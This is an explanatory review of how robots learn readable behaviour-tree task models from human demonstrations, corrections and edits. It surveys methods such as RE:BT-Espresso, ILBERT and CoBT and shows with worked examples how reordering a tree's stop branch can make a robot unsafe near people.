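# Readable robot task models learned from demonstration and correction, and the safety of editing them

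## How robots are taught tasks, and what makes a task model readable

In learning from demonstration, a person demonstrates a task and software derives the robot's behaviour from the recording. Writing robot code by hand requires an expert, and every change in the task or the workplace requires more code. *A Practical Roadmap to Learning from Demonstration for Robotic Manipulators in Manufacturing* (Barekatain, Habibi and Voos, 2024) points out that someone without robotics training can give a demonstration. This is useful in factories that make small batches of different products, because they need to re-teach their robots often.

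A robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it senses. Some methods store the policy as millions of numbers in a neural network, which nobody can read. Others store it as a diagram or a short program that a person can open, trace step by step and change. But a change can also introduce an error, which can cause a collision if the robot moves near people.

### Motions and tasks

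For a long time, robot arms recorded a person's movement and replayed it with slight modifications at most. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia et al., 2023) contrasts this with what people now expect, which is that a robot shown how to insert one chair leg should add the others and finish the chair. Besides a recorded path, this requires the robot to have learned which actions to take, in what order, and under what conditions.

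When a household robot puts a cup on the table, the motion is the path of its gripper from the dish rack to the table. The task is to do nothing if a cup is already there, and otherwise to get one from the rack, or from the cupboard if the rack is empty. Software can adapt the motion to a rack that has moved a little to the left, but not to an empty rack, because the motion doesn't include going to the cupboard.

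Barekatain and colleagues compare two jobs for an industrial arm. In plain pick-and-place, the arm always reaches, moves and places in that order, and software can reliably split a single recording into those steps. In pick-and-insert with tight tolerances, the part may fail to go in, and the arm then has to reposition it and try again. A recording of an insertion that works the first time doesn't show how to retry. They recommend that the teacher demonstrate each step and each recovery separately, and specify the order and the conditions by hand. Insertion also depends on force, so a robot that copies the path exactly can still fail.

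A task model holds the order of high-level actions, such as "fetch cup" or "insert part", and the conditions on them. Lower-level motion control carries out each action. People who call a robot's task model readable usually mean the upper layer of actions, order and conditions. How hard the arm pushes the part is typically specified elsewhere.

### Demonstrations, corrections and edits

A demonstration is a recorded example of a person performing the task or guiding the robot through it. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (Baraka, Idrees and colleagues) defines it more formally as a set of pairs, each containing a state and the action the teacher took in it. A demonstration shows the robot one way of doing the task that worked. It doesn't cover situations that did not come up or record the person's reasons. For example, a person may have taken the cup with the left hand because the right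 hand was full.

A correction is a statement or action, made once the robot has started to act, that shows what it should have done at a particular moment. Correcting a small fault takes less effort than giving a whole new demonstration, but Baraka and colleagues note that the teacher has to identify the error accurately and that corrections may not fully convey the behaviour the teacher wants. A correction's scope is often unclear too. "Not that cup" might refer to one cup, all glass cups, or any cup with something in it.

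An edit is a direct change to the stored task model: its conditions, actions, parameters or weights. Baraka and colleagues list four main teaching signals, including scoring the robot's behaviour and ranking several attempts, but editing is not among them. An edit makes clear what changed in the model, but unlike a demonstration, it doesn't include even one case in which the actions worked. It also takes effect wherever the changed part applies, including in situations the editor had not thought of. In *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, Colledanchise and Ögren (2017) mention an operator who wants a service robot to set the table before it does the dirty dishes. Swapping two entries would make this change, but the robot would then put setting the table first even when every plate is dirty.

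### Decision trees, state machines and behaviour trees

A decision tree is a set of nested yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. For example, it might test whether there is a cup on the table and, if not, whether there is one on the rack. The reader starts at the top and follows the answers down. According to Colledanchise and Ögren, the weakness of decision trees is that the action returns no information to the tree, which makes failures very hard to handle. If "fetch from rack" fails, the tree has no way to register the failure.

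A state machine is a set of named states, each running one behaviour, with conditions for moving between them. Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione (2026), in *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution*, give a small example with the states "find ball", "pick ball" and "place ball". They describe state machines as still the de facto standard for modelling robot behaviour, though no notation for whole missions has won general acceptance. State machines grow quickly when the robot has to react to surprises, because every reaction needs its own transition. If any of *n* states may follow any other, the machine needs *n*(*n* − 1) transitions, which is 20 for five states and 30 for six. Adding the sixth behaviour therefore means writing ten new transitions and rechecking the old ones.

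Game developers invented behaviour trees for computer-controlled characters, partly because state machines are hard to change. In principle, either can reproduce anything the other does, but they differ in how much a person has to edit to make a change.

A behaviour tree runs on a periodic signal, the tick, which starts at the root and travels down. A node executes only when it receives a tick, and it immediately returns one of three results to its parent: success, failure or running. The leaves are of two kinds. A condition checks a fact and returns success or failure, never running. An action does something and returns running until it has finished or failed. Above the leaves sit control nodes, and two of them do most of the work:

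- A sequence ticks its children from left to right. It stops at the first child that returns failure or running and passes that result up. It returns success only if all its children succeed.
- A fallback, which some authors call a selector, also ticks from left to right, but it stops at the first child that returns success or running. It returns failure only if all its children fail.

Behavior trees also have parallel and decorator nodes. A parallel node ticks all *N* of its children. It succeeds once *M* of them have succeeded and fails once more than *N* − *M* have failed. A decorator node has a single child and changes that child's result or limits its attempts, for example to three.

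The cup task fits into four nodes, a fallback with three children. The table follows it through four of the many ticks.

| Moment | "Cup on table?" | "Fetch from rack" | "Fetch from cupboard" | Fallback returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table empty, robot on its way to the rack | failure | running | no tick | running |
| Rack turns out to be empty | failure | failure | running | running |
| Cup stands on the table | success | no tick | no tick | success |
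| Somebody takes the cup away | failure | failure | running | running |

The last row shows why roboticists like these trees. When the cup vanishes, the condition fails at the next tick and the robot sets off again, even though nobody wrote a rule for that case.

The trace assumes that "fetch from rack" keeps returning failure immediately while the robot has the rack recorded as empty. The diagram does not show this assumption. If the action drove back to check the rack again, it would return running, the fallback would interrupt the trip to the cupboard, and the robot would shuttle between the rack and the cupboard. Colledanchise and Ögren acknowledge the general problem with the example of an "unlock door" action. When the door is already unlocked, the action may return success, or it may try the key again and fail. They address this by pairing each action with an explicit condition for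 its success.

The standard way to keep the arm still while a person's hand is in its path is to place a sequence above the cup fallback, with the condition "path clear?" as its first child and the fallback as its second. The sequence runs the check first at every tick. When a hand appears, the check fails, the sequence returns failure, and the fetching action gets no more ticks and has to stop. Reversing the two children removes this protection, because a sequence does not move past a child that is still running and so never reaches the check while the arm is moving.

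Even the correct order is safe only if the sequence starts again from its first child at every tick, as a plain sequence does in the textbook. Ghiorzi, Henkel and colleagues (2024), in *Execution Semantics of Behavior Trees in Robotics Applications*, observe that behaviour trees have no formal execution semantics, so the same tree can behave differently in different software. According to their comparison, the "Sequence" node in the BehaviorTree.CPP library has memory and resumes at the child that was running, so it would check the path once before the arm moves and not again. Stopping the arm also depends on the code inside the action, and Ghiorzi and colleagues assume in their definition that this happens within a single tick.

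### What "interpretable" can mean

Researchers call models like these interpretable, a word that covers several abilities a person can have separately. One is tracing the reason for a decision the robot has already made, such as finding that the arm stopped because the path check failed. Another is predicting what the robot will do in a new situation. The most demanding is changing the model and getting the intended effect.

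The cup tree shows the differences between explaining, predicting and editing fairly well. Anyone who knows the rules can explain why the robot stopped. Predicting whether it will go to the rack or the cupboard also requires knowing when the rack action returns failure, which is hidden in that action's code. Someone editing the tree has to predict how a version that has never run will behave in every situation it might meet, so a person who reads the existing tree perfectly well could still drag the path check to the wrong side.

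Researchers have mostly measured prediction. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) notes that policy interpretability has no clear definition, so any claim about it depends on the definition chosen. It adds that researchers do agree on "simulatability", roughly how well people understand a policy's actions given the states. Because human studies are expensive, the paper used computed proxies for simulatability. The proxies led to conclusions similar to those of user studies, and no single class of policy gave the best balance of readability and performance on every task. *ReShap* (2026) tested people directly. Participants saw selected states from Atari video games along with a readable policy and had to infer the agent's action, which tests prediction when the policy is visible. In a second task, they watched clips of agents and rated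 their trust in them on a five-point scale. Trust ratings don't measure any of the three abilities, and neither task involved changing the policy.

Colledanchise and Ögren call behaviour trees human readable because of their tree structure and modularity. These properties are a good reason to think that a person can replace one branch without rewiring the others, but only a test with people who make edits can show whether the new branch does what the person meant.

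### Why a safe demonstration can still produce an unsafe policy

The simplest way to learn a task from a recorded demonstration is behaviour cloning, which fits a policy to the recorded pairs of observation and action. Even a flawless demonstration covers only the states the teacher passed through. A slightly misaligned grasp takes the robot to a state outside the recording, where its next action is more likely to be wrong as well. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) therefore warns that low error in imitating the recording does not guarantee success once the robot acts.

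*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on how mistakes compound when a policy is learned from an expert. If the policy makes a mistake with probability *ε* at each step, measured on the states the expert visits, it can make as many as *T*²*ε* mistakes in expectation when it runs on its own for *T* steps. This is because the first mistake can come at any of the *T* steps and can lead to mistakes at every step after it. With *ε* at one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, the policy would make 0.1 mistakes on average if mistakes didn't affect later steps, while the bound is 10. Doubling the length of the task raises these figures to 0.2 and 40. The bound is a worst case, but some problems do show quadratic growth.

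Their remedy, DAgger, runs the learned policy, asks the expert for the right action in each state it reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again. The extra cost then grows as *uTε*, where *ε* now measures mistakes on the states the learner itself visits and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task. If the expert could recover within a few steps, *u* is small. If the mistake is irreversible, *u* can be as large as *T*, the length of the task, and the extra cost again grows quadratically. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the mistakes that matter most to safety, such as dropping a glass or hitting someone's hand. DAgger also has to let an imperfect policy make mistakes to collect its data, which was harmless in the driving and platform video games on which Ross and colleagues tested it.

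Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that when actions are continuous, a smooth, deterministic imitator's error in execution can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in a system that damps out disturbances by itself. With discrete actions, the growth is at most polynomial. Committing to several actions at a time reduced the error in their simulations, and sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the exponential growth. A task model that picks among named actions falls under the discrete case, but a learned movement that carries out one of those actions falls under the continuous case, as does a large neural policy that outputs motor commands directly.

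Even in familiar states, a robot can move differently from the person who taught it. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014) describes an earlier experiment in which a robot learned to swing up a pendulum from a human demonstration. The robot achieved the goal, but its hand moved quite differently from the person's because its grip and hand structure were different. A safety assessment of the person's movement would therefore not have covered the robot's. Eder and colleagues conclude that the assessment may have to be repeated on what the robot has learned, and they expect the mismatch to grow with the physical difference between teacher and robot.

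That conflicts with how safety engineers work. Under the guidance for collaborative industrial robots, then in draft, experts were to identify hazards and assess risks for one specific task, with the robot, workplace and task all finished before use. A robot that learns a new task "on the fly" has no finished task to assess. Eder and colleagues suggest building safety constraints into the learning algorithm, or generating a monitor that checks the robot while it runs and prevents violations, much as later researchers do with a component called a shield. Their position paper offers these proposals as research questions, and its evidence for the changed motion comes from one pendulum.

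## Learning a behaviour tree from recorded demonstrations

*Learning Behavior Trees from Demonstration* (French, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced BT-Espresso, which turns recorded demonstrations into a behaviour tree so that people without expert knowledge can teach a robot new tasks. *RE:BT-Espresso* (Wathieu, Groechel and colleagues, 2022) revised the method to produce shorter trees and use more kinds of node. In both methods, a programmer has already written the robot's actions, such as "fetch part" and "carry part", and the software learns when the robot should use each one.

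### From recorded rows to a tree

The conversion has five steps:

1. The software stores each moment of the demonstration as a row. Most columns hold what the robot sensed, such as the distance to the nearest person, and one column holds the action taken at that moment.
2. A standard learning algorithm fits a decision tree to the rows, with the sensed values as inputs and the action as the answer.
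3. Each path from the top of the decision tree to a leaf becomes a rule, with its tests joined by "and". When several paths end in the same action, "or" joins them.
4. Espresso, a program for simplifying logical expressions, shortens the rules without changing their meaning.
5. The software builds a branch for each action. A sequence stands for "and", a fallback stands for "or", and the action comes last, so it gets a tick only while its rule holds.

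Here is an illustrative example with eight invented rows, in which a robot takes parts to a workbench while a person walks about.

| Row | Distance to person | Holding a part? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 m | no | fetch part |
| 2 | 1.2 m | no | fetch part |
| 3 | 0.7 m | no | stop |
| 4 | 0.5 m | no | stop |
| 5 | 3.0 m | no | fetch part |
| 6 | 2.4 m | yes | carry part |
| 7 | 1.6 m | yes | stop |
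| 8 | 0.8 m | yes | stop |

The learning algorithm picks the test that leaves the least mixture of actions on either side. Here that is "person nearer than 1.0 m", which puts three of the four "stop" rows in their own group. Among the other five rows, "holding a part" separates the three "fetch part" rows from the other two. The last test, "person nearer than 2.0 m", separates row 6 from row 7.

The usual software sets a threshold automatically, halfway between the two neighbouring values, so 1.6 m and 2.4 m gave 2.0 m. If the person had been standing at 1.8 m in row 6, the threshold would have been 1.7 m. Someone reading the finished tree can see the threshold but not that it depends on two rows.

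| Action | Rule from the decision tree | Simplified rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | nearer than 1.0 m, or (at least 1.0 m and holding and nearer than 2.0 m) | nearer than 1.0 m, or (holding and nearer than 2.0 m) |
| Carry part | at least 1.0 m and holding and at least 2.0 m | holding and at least 2.0 m |
| Fetch part | at least 1.0 m and not holding | unchanged |

Espresso shortens the "stop" rule but not the "carry part" rule. It treats every condition as a separate true-or-false statement, so it doesn't use the fact that anyone at least 2.0 m away is also at least 1.0 m away. Wathieu and colleagues added a step that deletes a numerical condition when another condition in the same expression already implies it.

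They also factor out common conditions. Suppose the recording also showed the robot carrying parts past a person who stood behind a closed screen. The "carry part" rule would then have two alternatives, both containing the condition "holding a part". Factoring moves that condition to the front, so the tree checks it once before trying the alternatives.

The finished tree has three branches under a fallback:

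1. If the person is nearer than 1.0 m, or the robot is holding a part and the person is nearer than 2.0 m, stop.
2. If the robot is holding a part and the person is at least 2.0 m away, carry the part.
3. If the robot is not holding a part and the person is at least 1.0 m away, fetch a part.

Wathieu and colleagues put the branches under a parallel node by default, but also allow a fallback node. Either works here because only one branch's conditions can hold at a time.

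### Moving the stop branch

For the same reason, the order of the branches in the tree as learned doesn't affect what the robot does. A user could drag "stop" to the bottom and the robot would behave as before.

The order of the branches starts to matter once someone removes conditions that look redundant. If "stop" comes first under a fallback, the fallback ticks the second branch only when nobody is too near, so that branch's distance check looks redundant. Deleting the check doesn't change the robot's behaviour, and the branch becomes "if holding a part, carry it". Both conditions in the third branch can be deleted in the same way. Colledanchise and Ögren describe trees of this kind, in which position sets priority. In their example, "Stop if Overheated" comes first, then recharging, then everything else.

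Now suppose that a user moves "stop" below "carry part" in the tidied tree.

| Situation | "Stop" first | "Stop" below "carry part" |
|---|---|---|
| Not holding a part, person at 3.0 m | fetches | fetches |
| Not holding a part, person at 0.7 m | stops | stops |
| Holding a part, person at 2.4 m | carries | carries |
| Holding a part, person at 1.6 m | stops | carries |
| Holding a part, person at 0.8 m | stops | carries |

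At every tick, the fallback now tries "carry part" first. While the robot is holding a part, that branch returns running, so the fallback does not tick the "stop" branch, however close the person comes.

The robot still stops when its gripper is empty, so a user who tested the edit by stepping in front of an idle robot would miss the fault. Running the eight recorded rows through the edited tree would expose it, because the robot stopped in rows 7 and 8, where the edited tree carries on. This check takes little effort if the recording still exists. The longer tree was safer to rearrange because its "carry part" branch had its own distance check. Under a parallel root, the tidied tree would be faulty in any order, since "stop" and "carry part" would both get ticks.

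### Subtrees left for the user to attach

RE:BT-Espresso also produces suggested subtrees for a person to review and add by hand. One kind captures routines such as "fetch part, then carry part", which a decision tree trained only on what the robot senses can't find because it has no information about the robot's earlier actions. Wathieu and colleagues therefore add a column for the most recent action that differs from the current one. When a rule uses that column, they draw an arrow from the earlier action to the later one. Each chain of arrows becomes a sequence, with conditions in front of each action. They drop the condition on the previous action because the sequence already guarantees it. If the arrows form a loop, the result is a repeater, which reruns the sequence until something fails.

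The other kind deals with ambiguous demonstrations. Suppose ten "carry part" rows and eight "stop" rows end up in the same leaf of the decision tree. BT-Espresso keeps only the more frequent action, so "stop" disappears from that branch. RE:BT-Espresso keeps every action whose count is close enough to the highest. With the setting used in the tests, it would keep "stop" even with seven rows. The user then decides which actions to keep and whether the robot should run them together or try them in turn.

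Wathieu and colleagues warn that the suggested subtrees would cause collisions if the software attached them without human oversight. The main tree already has a branch for each action in those subtrees, so the robot could receive two commands at once under a parallel root.

In the worked example, a suggested routine might check that the person is at least 1.0 m away and the gripper is empty, fetch the part, check that the person is at least 2.0 m away, and carry the part. The routine needs a sequence with memory, because the gripper is no longer empty once the fetch succeeds. But with memory, the 2.0 m check would run only once, before the robot starts to carry the part, like the path check in the cup example. A user who attached this routine above the "stop" branch would create the same fault by accepting a suggestion. The software colours parts of the tree to help users recognise common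 structures, but Wathieu and colleagues had not yet tried this with users.

### How well RE:BT-Espresso recovered known trees

To compare the two methods on demonstrations for which they knew the right tree, Wathieu and colleagues generated random behaviour trees, each made of two or three subtrees, and ran them in a simulator. At each of 20,000 time steps, the simulator set the sensed values to random numbers between 0 and 1, ticked the tree once and recorded the result. Both methods then learned from the recording. Of 100 planned experiments, 98 finished and gave 234 subtrees. The other two had not finished after two weeks of computing.

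The measure was graph edit distance, roughly the number of nodes and connections that have to change to turn one tree into another. RE:BT-Espresso came closer to the original than BT-Espresso on 54 subtrees, tied on 178 and did worse on 2. To see how much the simplification steps contributed, Wathieu and colleagues switched off the suggested subtrees and counted the nodes in 2,250 generated trees. The median reduction was 7.82%, or about four nodes in a tree of 50. The largest was 31.25%, and 601 trees didn't shrink.

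This is a modest improvement on an artificial test. The random sensor values cover the range of what the robot could sense more evenly than a person's demonstration would. The comparison treated nodes of the same type as equal, so a tree with the right shape but the wrong distance threshold could still score well. Plain graph edit distance also ignores the left-to-right order of branches, so the safe and unsafe versions of the tidied tree above would count as identical.

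Wathieu and colleagues used smaller size as a proxy for readability. They assumed that removing redundant conditions makes a tree more interpretable, but did not test this by having people read the trees. The assumption seems reasonable when another condition implies the one removed. It is less convincing when the tree needs to show why a branch is safe to move, because a repeated check can be what makes the move safe.

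### Planning the tree from its goal

French and colleagues used BT-Espresso on a wheeled house-cleaning robot with an arm. In *Combining Context Awareness and Planning to Learn Behavior Trees from Demonstration*, Gustavsson, Iovino and colleagues (2021) object that the resulting tree encodes everything the robot can sense and do, including parts it never uses. The tree also can't produce behaviour that nobody demonstrated, even when the task requires it.

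In one method, the teacher guides the arm by hand and selects "pick", "place" or "drop" on a screen. Each action comes with the conditions it needs and the effects it has. The software infers the goal from how the demonstrations end and works backwards. If the goal requires a cube in a box, it adds an action that puts the cube there, then actions that meet the first action's conditions, and so on. One demonstration is enough to build a tree, but the robot then only repeats what the teacher did. The method needs at least three demonstrations to infer that a position is relative to the box and not to the robot.

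These trees can also become large. Putting one cube in a box took 16 nodes, stacking two towers took 101, and arranging cubes inside a larger box took 603. The last tree was so big partly because the software treated accidental features of the demonstrations, such as which cube came first, as requirements. A person can trace any single path through 603 nodes, but finding every part of the tree that an edit affects is much harder.

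Gustavsson and colleagues also asked 14 employees of the robot maker ABB to demonstrate a task with a tower of three cubes and a fourth cube in a box. They discarded two people's demonstrations. Seven of the other 12 chose the best actions, and their trees worked. Four chose the wrong way to release a cube. Three of these used "drop" for the tower, which has a looser tolerance than "place", so the tree still counted the task as done if the tower came apart and the cubes landed close together. After watching the tree run, these users were allowed to change the action label, and this small edit fixed the problem.

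The twelfth person's demonstrations led the software to define the tower's position relative to the cube in the box. When that cube moved, the robot tried to move the base of the tower with it and caused a collision. Combining these demonstrations with those of other users corrected the error. In this version, a teacher who wanted to add a second cube to a learned task had to edit the tree by hand or repeat the whole demonstration. Some later methods let people refine a tree while the robot runs.

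### Learning the movements as well

All these methods need a programmer to supply the actions. *Beyond Predefined Actions* (Cáceres Domínguez, Schaffernicht and Stoyanov, 2025) presents a method that learns the actions and the tree from the same demonstration. Each action is a dynamic movement primitive, a formula that treats the movement as a damped spring pulling the arm towards a goal. A learned force added to the spring shapes the path. The start and goal can change while the learned shape stays the same.

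The software first fits one primitive to the whole recorded movement and compares its path with the original, allowing for differences in timing. If the paths differ by more than a threshold, it cuts the movement in half and tries again on the shorter piece. This continues until every piece has a primitive that fits. The pieces then serve as action labels, and RE:BT-Espresso learns when to use each.

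In the experiments, a camera recorded a person scooping up a tennis ball with a shovel and taking it to one of two stations. The robot also recorded whether the start and each station were occupied, and whether an obstacle stood in front of the first station. Learning from one demonstration took about 27 seconds. The robot succeeded in 21 of 25 trials on the first version of the task and in all 25 on each of the other two versions.

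In the four failures, the ball bounced off the edge of the station because the shovel was too close to horizontal. The robot had followed the recorded angle closely, so Cáceres Domínguez and colleagues blame the camera's estimate of the angle during the demonstration. Someone reading the tree would not find this kind of error, because it is part of the learned movement.

They then merged the three recordings into one tree and changed the situation while the robot was scooping up the ball, for example by occupying the station it was heading for. The robot switched to the right alternative in 59 of 60 trials. They didn't test changes made after the scoop, because by then the robot could only halt.

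Finally, they edited the tree themselves, adding a branch that sweeps the table with the shovel when the ball falls off. The robot responded correctly in all 20 trials. A user can add a condition to a tree in seconds, but the robot has to be able to sense it. This edit also required a marker on the shovel blade, because none of the original four facts showed whether the ball was still there.

Cáceres Domínguez and colleagues acknowledge that the learned movements don't correspond to intuitive labels, which makes the tree harder to interpret. A reader can see that the robot runs a particular movement primitive when an obstacle is present, but not whether the arm goes over the obstacle or around it. To learn longer tasks, *BT-TL-DMPs* (2025) combines behaviour trees and movement primitives with temporal logic, a notation for stating what must always or eventually be true.

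### Editing a tree with an assistant

Someone still needs to check and edit a tree learned by any of these methods. Practitioners tend to like the format. In *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems* (2026), people at a company that had used state machines reported that behaviour trees were easier to understand, but their perception doesn't show what they could do with one.

Styrud, Iovino and colleagues (2026) tested performance in *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees*. Their program, BETR-GUI, has a drag-and-drop editor, a simulator and an AI assistant. The user describes the goal instead of demonstrating the task. A language model, GPT-4, helps translate the goal into conditions, and a planner works backwards from those conditions to build a behaviour tree. Two optimisation methods then try to improve the tree. The user can load the assistant's tree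 into the editor, change it and send it back to the assistant.

Sixty people, mostly engineering or computing students and software developers, had 15 minutes for each of three simulated tasks, such as setting a table. Each person used the full program, a version without the assistant, and a version with one part of the assistant missing. The score took into account progress towards the goal, tree size, failed actions and energy use. A two-node tree that fails immediately would score 0, and the best result any participant achieved was set at 100.

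| Version | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Person with the full assistant | 91.1 |
| Assistant alone, after a person set the goal | 88.1 |
| Person with the assistant, no planner | 43.4 |
| Person with the assistant, no language model | 39.9 |
| Person without the assistant | 30.2 |

People did far better with the assistant than without it, but most of the gain came from the tree the assistant had already built. Human editing added about three points, a small but statistically significant difference. Without the planner or the language model, the first suggestion solved no part of the task, and people did not score significantly better than with no assistant. The users were technically trained and good solutions had only around 15 nodes, but several users still wrote that they found behaviour trees or fallback nodes hard to grasp.

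Some users also declined a suggested tree that already solved the task, said they could do better, and then failed to find a solution. Styrud and colleagues take this as a sign that the program needs to earn users' trust. More trust would have helped these users, but it would hurt someone whose assistant suggests a faulty tree.

In the editor, a user can lock a node so that the assistant can't change or remove it. The assistant can still add nodes, so locking a "stop" branch would not by itself prevent the assistant from adding a new branch above it. The score used in the optimisation contained no term for coming too close to a person, so it would not have penalised such a tree for letting the robot do so.

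None of the tasks tested this. Styrud and colleagues made every task fully predictable, which ruled out random events such as a person walking up to the robot. Early trials had suggested that users could not build trees for random events in the time available.

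## Correcting a robot's task model while it works

A person who notices a fault in a learned tree may not want to demonstrate the whole task again. *Interactively learning behavior trees from imperfect human demonstrations* (Scherf, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) describes ILBERT, a system that learns a first tree from three demonstrations. When the robot gets stuck, ILBERT asks the user what to do and changes the tree. In the test task, a robot arm picks up an empty drinks carton and drops it into a bin. If the lid is on the bin, the robot has to move the lid first.

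### From video to conditions

A depth camera films the person doing the task by hand. Software tracks the hand and the markers on the carton, bin and lid, and reduces each video frame to a few distances, such as wrist to carton, carton to bin and thumb to index finger. A classifier trained on other people's labelled videos then matches each frame to one of the robot's ready-made actions, such as "move to carton" or "grasp carton".

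ILBERT uses ranges to describe when an action applies. An action's pre-condition is the range that each distance covered while people were performing the action. The post-condition uses only the last three frames of the action, and only the distances that the action reliably changes. To find these distances, the software measures how much each distance changes from start to end, how many frames show a quick change, and how much the final value varies between demonstrations. For example, grasping changes the finger distance but not the distance from the lid to the bin.

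Suppose a person puts the carton 40, 44 and 47 cm from the bin in the three demonstrations. "Move to carton" then gets the pre-condition that the carton is roughly 40 to 47 cm from the bin. If the carton is later 55 cm away, the condition fails, even though the arm could easily reach it.

Like the planner of Gustavsson and colleagues, the software builds the tree backwards from the goal, but nobody has to write the conditions by hand. Each action sits under a fallback node, to the right of its post-condition, so the robot skips an action whose effect already holds. The tree also keeps checking an action's pre-conditions while it runs. In one trial, somebody took the carton out of the gripper while the robot was carrying it to the bin, and the robot went back for it.

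Scherf and colleagues add that a check for a person standing too close would be easy to include. But they give the tick rate as 0.1 Hz, or one tick every ten seconds. If that figure is right, the check could run up to ten seconds after someone steps too close, which is too late to reliably protect them.

### What the software asks the user

ILBERT treats any distance outside its range as a failure. If a pre-condition fails, a tablet shows which actions the robot is about to try and asks whether they are right. If a post-condition fails, it asks whether the last action worked. ILBERT then changes the task model according to the answer.

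| Problem | User's response | Change to the tree |
|---|---|---|
| The carton stands where nobody put it in the demonstrations | Confirms the planned action | Wider pre-condition |
| The robot tries to repeat an action it has already finished | Names the action that should come next | Wider post-condition |
| An action works but ends outside the expected range | Confirms that it worked | Wider post-condition |
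| The lid is on the bin and nobody demonstrated moving it | Demonstrates the missing actions | New subtree in place of the failed condition |

To widen a range, the software moves the limit to the current reading and adds a margin of 10%. With the carton at 55 cm, the upper limit would rise from 47 to 60.5 cm. The margin keeps small tracking errors from triggering the same question again. It also means the robot accepts every position up to 60.5 cm, although the user approved only the one at 55 cm.

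### What people demonstrated and how far corrections helped

In a pilot study, Scherf and colleagues asked 22 people to demonstrate the task three times and vary what they did, without telling them how to vary it. Five said they hadn't deliberately varied anything, because they forgot or didn't know what to vary. Others changed their grip, speed or path, which did little to show the robot when each action applies. Some moved the carton by less than 10 cm between demonstrations, and only four people used the lid at all. Ten people said they had adapted their movements to what they expected a robot to do.

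These demonstrations led to three kinds of failure. The ranges were too narrow when people varied their demonstrations too little. Post-conditions failed when the robot's version of an action ended differently from the person's. The tree could not deal with the lid if the person had never moved it. Some people also started with their hand already above the carton, so their demonstrations left out an action the robot needed.

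For the main study, Scherf and colleagues gave 20 new participants stricter instructions, telling them to keep the hand wide open except when grasping and to start and end near the gripper. Even so, the software built a working tree for only ten people. For the other ten, the classifier got the sequence of actions wrong in at least one demonstration, sometimes because the camera lost track of the hand or the carton. With labels added by hand, the software built 14 working trees. In the other six cases, it missed the change in finger distance and left grasping or releasing out of the tree. The questions on the tablet could not help here, because they only start once there is a tree to run.

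The ten participants without a working tree continued with a prepared one. The robot then completed the task twice for all 20 participants, with their help. Among those who used their own trees, the average number of corrections fell from about 6.6 in the first run to 1.9 in the second. This is good evidence that the corrections carried over to a repeat of the same task. It doesn't show how often the robot would have succeeded alone, or whether the corrected trees would work with a different arrangement of objects. Participants liked the system overall but rated its speed as roughly neutral. They had to restart the task on the tablet after every correction.

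Many of the first-run failures came from differences between human and robot movements. For example, the robot approached the carton from a point above it, farther away than any hand had been in the demonstrations. In the second run, one user caused five of the 16 pre-condition failures by confusing "move to trash" with "move to trashcan". The robot kept failing at the same point until the user noticed the mistake.

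This test did not include the lid. Scherf and colleagues show one example in which new demonstrations add a subtree for moving it, so there is no evidence yet of how well non-experts can extend a tree this way.

### Demonstrating again instead of correcting

A system that learns quickly enough may not need corrections, because the user can demonstrate the task again. *CoBT* (Jain, Long and colleagues, 2024) builds a tree from one demonstration in about 7.5 seconds. The person guides the arm by hand, and the software cuts the recording into actions where the gripper's speed changes. For each action, it records whether the gripper is open, whether it is near the object, and whether the object has moved nearer to its goal. Whichever of these conditions change during the action become its effects. The software stores the motion as a movement primitive, as in the work of Cáceres Domínguez and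 colleagues.

When the robot runs the tree, it repeats each action until its effects hold, so if someone moves the cube during a grasp, the robot reaches for it again. Across seven manipulation tasks, the robot succeeded in 128 of 140 ordinary trials and in 48 of 50 trials in which someone moved an object during the run. The reported success rate of about 93% combines both kinds of trial, and the rate for ordinary trials alone is 91%. Two of the tasks needed no new demonstration because the software combined existing trees, such as one for opening a drawer and one for placing a cube.

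The robot did worst at inserting a cube into a slot 5 mm wider than the cube, where it succeeded in 16 of 20 trials. Jain and colleagues attributed these four failures mainly to errors in locating objects. The limits of the arm's joints caused six failures in other tasks, including both failures that occurred after someone had moved an object. In two pouring trials, the robot tried to carry the cup to the far side of its target and caused a collision. Jain and colleagues ran all trials at half speed or slower for safety.

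Jain and colleagues also asked ten people who had never taught a robot by demonstration to teach two tasks, opening a drawer and moving a cube. Of their 20 demonstrations, 19 produced a tree that the robot could run, and the other produced contradictory conditions. In one of the usable trees, the software had merged grasping the drawer handle and pulling it into a single action, and the robot failed in two of five trials. The person teaching the robot could not tell the software where to separate the two actions. Jain and colleagues leave corrections of this kind to future work. Until then, the user has to repeat the demonstration and hope that the software divides it better.

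### Corrections about things the robot cannot sense

*Collaborative programming of robotic task decisions and recovery behaviors* (Eiband, Willibald and colleagues, 2022) stores the task as a graph. The links are actions, and the nodes are points where the robot decides what to do next. The robot senses its position, the forces on its gripper and how far the gripper is open, but has no camera.

The user guides the arm through the task once, and the robot repeats it. From the two recordings, the software calculates an expected value and a normal spread for each reading at each moment. In later runs, it measures how unusual a reading is by its Mahalanobis distance, which for a single reading is

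|measured value − expected value| ÷ standard deviation.

A force 3 N above the expected value has a distance of 3 if the standard deviation is 1 N, but 1 if the standard deviation is 3 N. The software sets the alarm threshold at the largest distance found in the two recordings. If the distance stays above this threshold for 0.6 seconds, the robot stops and asks the user whether the situation needs a new action or belongs to the current one.

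In one demonstration, the robot sorted boxes by size. A lighter box triggered the force alarm. Because weight didn't matter, the user chose to refine the existing action, and the software widened the range of forces it treated as normal. When a box of a different size triggered the gripper alarm, the user demonstrated a new place to put it. The software added a decision point at the grasp, where the robot compares the gripper opening with the opening it expects for each action.

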